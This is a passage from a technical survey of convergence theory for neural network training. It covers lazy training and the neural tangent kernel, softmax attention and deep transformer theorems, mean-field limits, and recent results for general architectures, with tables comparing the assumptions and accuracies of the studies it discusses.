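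The optimisation error does not depend on the number of tokens. For tokens of norm at most one, the covariance matrix in the attention gradient has trace at most one, however many tokens there are. In an experiment where the next value of a series depended on the value L steps earlier, recurrent networks had larger and more variable gradients than the transformer, and their predictions got worse as L grew. The transformer's error stayed roughly constant, but it had to keep L + 1 values in memory.

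### Infinitely deep and wide transformers

These attention theorems cover a single layer. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) names only two studies of networks with several softmax attention layers, and both train the layers one at a time. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) analyses training all the layers together, in the limit of infinitely many layers and heads. In this limit the tokens follow a differential equation in depth, like the hidden vector of a neural ODE, except that attention couples the paths of all tokens in an example. The network consists of attention layers with skip connections, and its key matrix is the identity.

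The linear rate depends on the attention kernels, one for each depth. Let λ(t) be the smallest eigenvalue of these kernels at training time t, averaged over depth. Barboni and colleagues prove the PL inequality ‖∇Φ‖² ≥ (C/n)·λ(t)·Φ, where Φ is the average loss and C depends on the size of the weights. If λ(t) stays above some λ > 0 and the weights stay bounded, the loss falls at least as fast as exp(−Cλt/n). Both conditions are assumed to hold throughout training. Barboni and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on λ(t) is hard to guarantee in advance, but suggest checking it numerically during training.

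A second theorem needs conditions only at the start. Let λ₀ be the averaged smallest eigenvalue of the part of the kernel that comes from the value matrices. If λ₀ is positive and

Φ(0) < C·λ₀³/n³,

the loss converges to zero at a linear rate. The path argument from the previous section explains the cube. The PL constant is of order λ₀/n, so the weights travel a distance of order √(nΦ(0)/λ₀). The eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2 within a distance of order λ₀/n, and the condition keeps the first distance below the second. Infinite width does not make the movement small here, because the heads enter the output as an average, without the factor 1/√m of the kernel regime. A small initial loss has to do so instead. For n = 100 and λ₀ = 0.1, the initial loss must be below 10⁻⁹, up to the constant.

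Barboni and colleagues prove that λ₀ is positive when all value matrices start at zero, the other attention parameters are spread widely enough and the data satisfy a condition on the functions

gⱼ(q) = log Σₗ exp(q·xₗ), with the sum over the tokens of example j.

No weighted sum of these functions may be affine (linear plus a constant) unless all the weights are zero. This condition holds with probability one if every example has at least two tokens and all tokens are independent draws from a distribution with a density. It fails if one example is a shifted copy of another, because adding the same vector a to every token only adds q·a to the function.

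But with value matrices of zero, the network returns its input token unchanged. If the loss is the squared distance to a target token, the initial loss is below the threshold only if every target nearly equals its input. The positivity result and the second theorem together therefore cover only such targets.

| | Proved | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Well-conditioned last-layer outputs at the start and throughout training | Independent tokens, dissimilar examples |
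| Qin and colleagues | Linear rate from a suitable start | Full-rank initial weights of suitable scale |
| Arda and colleagues | Small linearisation error near the start | Labels from the kernel's function class; projection after each step |
| Barboni and colleagues, first theorem | Linear rate while the kernels stay well-conditioned | Conditioning and bounded weights throughout training |
| Barboni and colleagues, second theorem | Conditioning throughout training; positive λ₀ for random tokens and zero value matrices | Very small initial loss |

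Other transformer theorems from 2026 concern specific learning tasks instead of arbitrary labels, and they use width differently. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer recovers the model that generated its labels, and that the expected loss on new data falls in proportion to one over the number of steps, with a matching lower bound. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a one-layer transformer to imitate a step of gradient descent on examples in its input. The proof derives a linear rate from a PL inequality, but the training loss cannot reach zero because the transformer cannot reproduce the step exactly.

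## Convergence when the weights move far: objections to the kernel regime and later results, 2019 to 2026

Most convergence theorems for finite networks keep the weights so close to their random start that the tangent kernel hardly changes. The main objection is that if the kernel never changes, the network's features, meaning the internal quantities it computes from an input, stay as random as they were at the start. Engineers usually credit the accuracy of deep networks to features learned during training, so the theorems may describe a different kind of training from the one engineers use. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, raised the same objection to infinitely wide Bayesian networks. Choices such as the depth and the initial variance fix the kernel of such a network, so it cannot learn any representation of the data.

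### Why a large output scale makes training lazy

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced lazy training to the scale of the output. Their argument applies to any differentiable model h(w) whose output is zero at the initial weights w₀. They train αh(w) for a large α and divide the loss by α² to keep the speed of training comparable. To reach a label y, h has to change by only y/α, so the weights move a distance of order 1/α. Over such a short distance, almost any smooth function is close to its linear approximation.

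The effect appears even in a model with a single weight. Let h(w) = w² − 1, start at w = 1, and train αh(w) to fit the label 1. Training ends where w² = 1 + 1/α. The tangent kernel of h is the squared slope, 4w², so it grows from 4 to 4(1 + 1/α). It doubles for α = 1 and grows by 1 per cent for α = 100.

For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues measure laziness by

κ = ‖h(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²,

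where Dh and D²h are the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. Training is lazy when κ is far below one. For a two-layer network with a factor α(m) in front of the sum over its m neurons, κ is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(m·α(m)). The NTK factor 1/√m makes both terms small. With the factor 1/m, the second term stays of order one however wide the network is.

Width therefore leads to lazy training only through the scaling. A sum of m neurons divided by √m is √m times their average, so the output scale grows with the width. Fang, Dong and Zhang (2020), in *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, write the network as an average times α and note that the kernel view requires α of order √m. Large initial weights also raise the output scale of a ReLU network, which is why the special initializations made such narrow networks possible.

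Chizat and colleagues also prove global convergence for smooth models. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix of h at the start. If λ is positive and

α > 32 · ‖y‖ · ‖Dh(w₀)‖ · Lip(Dh) / λ^(3/2),

where Lip(Dh) is the Lipschitz constant of the first derivative, gradient flow on the squared loss satisfies ‖e(t)‖ ≤ exp(−λt/4)‖e(0)‖. The theorem does not mention neurons or layers. For a network with one smooth hidden layer in the NTK parameterisation, the condition becomes m ≳ n³/λ³, with λ now the eigenvalue for the network itself. This is the width that the Hessian argument gave.

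If the model has too few weights to fit everything, lazy training still converges, but in general only to a local minimum. Chizat and colleagues observed this when they trained a network of 50 neurons on a loss over the whole input distribution. SGD stopped at a poor solution when the initial weights were large but did well when they were small.

### What the lazy networks could and could not fit

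In their main synthetic test, Chizat and colleagues generated labels with a "teacher" network of three ReLU neurons and trained a student network of 50 neurons on 1,000 points from a 100-dimensional sphere. As the initial weights grew, the test error rose until it matched that of the linearised model. In a two-dimensional version, small and large initial weights both led to nearly zero training loss, but the student's neurons turned towards the teacher's directions only when the initial weights were small.

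They then trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, with eight times the original number of channels in VGG-11 and seven times in the residual network, since width usually helps. They made the networks lazy by setting α to 10⁷.

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, standard training | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| Wide ResNet, standard training | 99.4 | 91.0 |
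| Wide ResNet, lazy | 55.0 | 56.7 |

Even a linear method on random features reached 84.2 per cent test accuracy. Chizat and colleagues accept that very wide networks with a standard initialization are lazy, but they claim that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

One reply to the objection about test accuracy is that the convergence theorems were meant to explain fitting, not generalisation. They hold even for random labels, about which no network can learn anything useful, so it is not a defect that they leave out feature learning. The low training accuracies are harder to explain this way. The lazy networks had far more weights than examples but fitted only about 60 per cent of the examples, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a badly conditioned linearised model. When the smallest eigenvalues of the kernel matrix are tiny, a guarantee of eventual convergence is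 of little practical use. The standard networks fitted the data quickly, so something outside the kernel regime helped them to fit as well as to generalise.

### Finite networks against their kernels

The kernels are more competitive than these figures suggest. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) compared three ReLU architectures with their infinitely wide limits on CIFAR-10. The architectures were a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 neurons and two convolutional networks with eight layers of 512 channels, one with global average pooling and one without. As a baseline, they trained each network on the squared loss with small steps, the setting closest to the theory. They then added changes that should break the match with the kernel, such as larger steps and weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

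The table gives test accuracies in per cent for networks in the NTK parameterisation.

| Architecture | Baseline network | With large steps, weight decay and early stopping | Average of 64 baseline networks | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2 | 55.4 | 58 | 58.3 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7 | 77.5 | 71 | 66.8 |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80.6 | 82.4 | 85 | 77.0 |

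For fully connected networks, the kernel was more accurate than each individual finite network. Averaging 64 networks from different random starts closed the gap, so the finite networks were less accurate mainly because of the randomness of their initial weights. For convolutional networks without pooling, the kernel was more accurate than the baseline network but clearly less accurate than networks trained outside the kernel regime. With pooling, even the baseline network was more accurate than its kernel. How well a kernel describes a trained network therefore depends on the architecture.

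Weight sharing has no effect on the limiting kernel of a convolutional network without pooling. Lee and colleagues also tested networks on shifted images. The wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, while a narrower convolutional network, with 128 channels and weight decay, lost much less. They conjecture that a network can exploit weight sharing only far from the kernel regime.

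They also trained the linearised version of the pooling network for more than 10 million steps, but its training accuracy never reached 90 per cent and its test accuracy was about 70 per cent. Pooling worsens the conditioning of the kernel matrix by a factor equal to the number of pixels, here 1,024, which slows the linearised network's training by the same factor. The non-linear network fitted the data without this difficulty.

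### How the kernel changes during training

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) followed the tangent kernel of a 20-layer residual network through 200 epochs (passes over the data) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured the distance between two kernel matrices as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores changes in overall size. The kernel changed very fast for the first two or three epochs, then slowly and at a roughly constant speed, even when the step size stayed fixed.

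To find out when the kernel becomes useful, they trained the full network up to some epoch, replaced it with its linearisation at that point, and trained the linear model from there. Linearising at the random start gave the classical kernel regime. Linearising after three or four epochs cut that regime's error to a third or less. When they linearised after 30 to 90 epochs, the linear model matched the fully trained network. A fixed kernel can therefore describe the later part of training well, once the network has learned the kernel.

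The fast early phase also determines which solution the network reaches. Fort and colleagues copied a partly trained network and trained the copies further on different random batches. Copies made in the first epochs ended in separate regions of low error, with a barrier of high error on the straight line between them. Copies made after two to three epochs had no such barrier between them.

Non-linear training still beat the linearised model when the steps were very small, so step size does not explain the whole difference. This advantage appeared only if the comparison started within the first few epochs. In principle, a kernel-style convergence proof could start from the network at epoch four. It would need a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of a learned kernel, but the existing bounds rely on the independence of the initial random weights.

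### Depth relative to width

The kernel also stops being predictable when the depth is comparable to the width. In a ReLU network with He initialization, the random factors by which the layers multiply the squared length of the signal have variance 5/m each. After L layers the squared length therefore has mean 1 and variance (1 + 5/m)ᴸ − 1, which is close to e^(5L/m) − 1. For 100 layers, its standard deviation relative to the mean is:

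| Width m | Depth over width | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1 | 11 |

Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the variance of the kernel's diagonal entries also grows exponentially with L/m. If depth and width grow to infinity in proportion, the kernel stays random, whereas with fixed depth it becomes deterministic. They also computed the expected change in the kernel over the first step of SGD, which does not vanish in the proportional limit. A very deep and very wide network can therefore learn features from the data even in the NTK parameterisation.

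In *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, Seleznova and Kutyniok extended the analysis to other initial variances. The randomness of the kernel grows exponentially with L/m in the chaotic phase and on its border with the ordered phase, where He initialization puts ReLU networks, but not in the ordered phase itself.

Zheng, Wang and Yang (2026) conclude in *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* that the frozen-kernel approximation fails once depth is no longer negligible compared with width. The convergence theorems avoid this problem by requiring widths far larger than the depth. Narrower networks may still reach zero loss, since a random kernel can be positive definite, but proofs for them cannot compare the kernel with a fixed limit or assume that it stays near its initial value.

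### Mean-field limits with two layers

If a two-layer network has the factor 1/m, the output is an average over neurons, and changing it by a fixed amount requires the typical neuron to move by a fixed amount. Features therefore change at any width. As m grows, the list of neurons turns into a probability distribution ρ over weight vectors θ, and

f(x) = ∫ φ(θ, x) dρ(θ),

where φ(θ, x) is the output of one neuron. Researchers call this the mean-field limit, after the physics of large systems of particles. Gradient flow becomes a partial differential equation for ρ.

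The loss is convex as a function of ρ, because f is linear in ρ. Convexity alone does not guarantee convergence to a global minimum, because gradient flow cannot move mass freely. Let V(θ) be the rate at which the loss changes when a little mass is added at θ. Each neuron moves downhill on V, and the flow stops when the slope of V is zero at every neuron. At a global minimum with zero loss, V is zero everywhere. A stationary distribution can fail to be optimal if V is negative somewhere that has no neurons.

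In 2018, Chizat and Bach proved that if the initial neurons of a two-layer network cover every direction and the gradient flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. Their result applies to neurons that are homogeneous in their weights.

### Mean-field limits with many layers

Deeper networks are harder to describe in this way. Each neuron in the second hidden layer receives an average of the first layer's outputs, weighted by its own incoming weights. If those weights start independent with mean zero, this average tends to zero as the width grows, and the neurons of a middle layer become copies of one another. Nguyen and Pham proved that independent initial weights cause a strong degeneracy of this kind in networks with four or more layers of weights. Their global convergence theorem for such depths therefore uses a correlated initialization that keeps the neurons diverse. The theorem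 also assumes that the limiting training process converges, and it does not cover residual networks.

Residual networks avoid the degeneracy because the skip connection carries the input itself to every layer. Lu and co-authors (2020) found that in the mean-field limit of these networks, every local minimiser of the loss is global. According to *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Multi-Layer ResNets with Homogeneous Activation Functions* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2021), Lu and co-authors established convergence for a modified version of the true gradient flow.

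Ding and colleagues study the true flow. Their layers are

x⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ʰ⁾ + (1/(mL)) Σᵣ φ(θₕᵣ, x⁽ʰ⁾),

so each layer adds an average over its neurons with a residual scale of 1/L. In the limit of infinite depth and width, there is one distribution of neurons for each depth, and the signal follows a differential equation. Two theorems connect this limit to training.

The first concerns finite networks. Up to any fixed training time S, the loss of a finite network stays within ε of the limit's loss with probability 1 − q if

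m > C/(ε²q) and L > C/ε.

The constant C depends on S, the initial distribution and the size of the inputs, but not on the number of examples n. In the kernel regime, the required width grows with n because the network must be wide enough to keep the smallest eigenvalue of an n by n matrix away from zero. For ε = q = 0.01, the condition requires 10⁶·C neurons per layer and 100·C layers.

The second theorem concerns the limit and proves that the loss at the end of training is zero. Its proof is by contradiction. Suppose that each neuron's output is 2-homogeneous in its weights, so that doubling θ multiplies φ by four. The function V is then 2-homogeneous as well, and the squared length of a neuron's weights changes at the rate

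d‖θ‖²/dt = −4V(θ).

If the final loss were positive, V would be negative in some direction. Near that direction V(θ) is at most −c‖θ‖² for some c > 0, so the squared length of neurons there would grow at least as fast as e^(4ct). This is a contradiction, because the average squared length of the neurons stays bounded if their distribution converges.

The argument works only if some neurons lie in the right direction. An earlier paper by the same group assumed that the final distribution covers the whole weight space, a condition that Ding and colleagues call unrealistic. The newer theorem requires only that, at a single depth, the initial neurons separate a small sphere from a larger one, so that every path from one sphere to the other meets a neuron. A uniform distribution on a sphere between the two satisfies this condition.

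The theorem still assumes that the neurons can approximate any continuous function and that the activation is smoother than the ReLU. It also assumes that the flow converges and that V satisfies a regularity condition at the limit, and one cannot check either before training. The theorem gives no convergence rate. Since C depends on the training time, the two results together show only that a large enough finite network gets below any given loss at some time. The 2018 limit theorem showed the same for the constant kernel.

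### Fixed widths and a moving kernel

Two papers from 2026 assume neither infinite width nor a constant kernel. One, by Zheng and colleagues, changes the training algorithm. At each outer step, the algorithm minimises the loss plus a penalty on the distance from the network's previous function, using a method that corrects the gradient for the geometry of the network's outputs. With a strong enough penalty, the functions within reach form a smooth surface on which the problem behaves like a strongly convex one. The iterates end close to the global minimum at any fixed width. This assumes that the network can approximate every exact step to a given precision, which a narrow network could fail to do.

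In *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (June 2026), Wang analyses ordinary gradient descent. The theorem covers networks built from residual blocks, including feedforward, convolutional and attention blocks with layer or batch normalisation, and therefore covers multi-layer transformers. The functions in these blocks must be analytic, which allows GELU and tanh but not ReLU. The inputs must come from a distribution with a density, and the labels can be any vectors of the same dimension d as the inputs.

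Only one block has to meet a width condition. For example, if the last feedforward block has more than nd hidden neurons (100,000 for n = 1,000 and d = 100), the other blocks can have any width.

The proof uses the kernel matrix, now of size nd by nd, but does not ask it to stay near its starting value. Its determinant is an analytic function of the weights, and an analytic function that is non-zero somewhere vanishes only on a set of zero volume. Gradient descent visits a countable sequence of points. For all but finitely many step sizes, an update does not squash a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume, so almost every initialization leads to a path that never meets a singular kernel matrix. (The proof also needs an arbitrarily small adjustment to the scale of the blocks.)

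Let μₛ be the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix at step s, which is therefore always positive. With the loss Φ averaged over the examples and K a bound on its curvature in a suitable ball, the theorem gives

Φ(k) ≤ Φ(0) · Πₛ (1 − η(1 − ηK/2) · 2μₛ/n)

for as long as the gradient norm is above a chosen tolerance ε. From this Wang concludes that gradient descent reaches the region where the gradient norm is at most ε.

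This is the error recursion of 2018, except that Wang shows only that each μₛ is positive. The kernel-regime proofs keep μₛ above a fixed positive number, which makes the product fall exponentially. Without such a bound, the product need not tend to zero. For instance, if the factors were 1 − 1/(s + 2)², each would be less than one, but the product would approach ½.

A small gradient does not guarantee a small loss either. If training ends at a point where the gradient norm is at most ε and the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel is μ, the PL inequality bounds the loss by nε²/(2μ). For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01 this bound is 0.05/μ, which is 50 if μ has fallen to 0.001.

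A condition comparing the gradient with the direction to some stationary point keeps the path bounded. Every continuously differentiable loss satisfies it with a constant of at most R/ε, where R is the radius of the ball and ε is the tolerance. Without a better constant, R grows like 1/ε and is more than 200 for an initial loss of 1 and ε = 0.01. The curvature bound K grows with R, so a smaller tolerance then also requires smaller steps.

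Wang estimates that, with the common Xavier initialization, the allowed step size depends on the depth and on the narrow dimensions of the weight matrices, but not on the largest width. In the kernel regime, the step size shrinks like 1/m in the standard parameterisation but not in the NTK parameterisation. Xavier initialization also makes the very wide block contribute less to the smallest eigenvalue as it gets wider. After layer normalisation, the input to each GELU there has size about √(2d/m), which is below 0.05 in the example above if the biases start at zero, and GELU is almost linear so close to zero.

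A separate theorem about the loss landscape shows that the kernel matrix is non-singular outside a set of weights with zero volume, so every stationary point there is a global minimum with zero loss. But Wang does not claim that gradient descent reaches a global minimum, and it could approach a stationary point inside the zero-volume set without ever entering that set.

| | Kernel regime (Du, Lee and colleagues) | Mean field (Ding and colleagues) | General architectures (Wang) |
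|---|---|---|---|
| Width | Order n⁴ or more in every layer | Infinite; finite networks follow for a fixed time | One block wider than nd |
| Movement of a typical neuron | About 1/√m | Order one | No limit set by the width |
| Assumed about the training path | Nothing | The flow converges to a regular limit | Nothing beyond a generic start and step size |
| Conclusion | Loss tends to zero | Loss of the limit is zero | Gradient norm falls to ε |
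| Rate | Linear, with a known constant | None | Depends on μₛ along the path |
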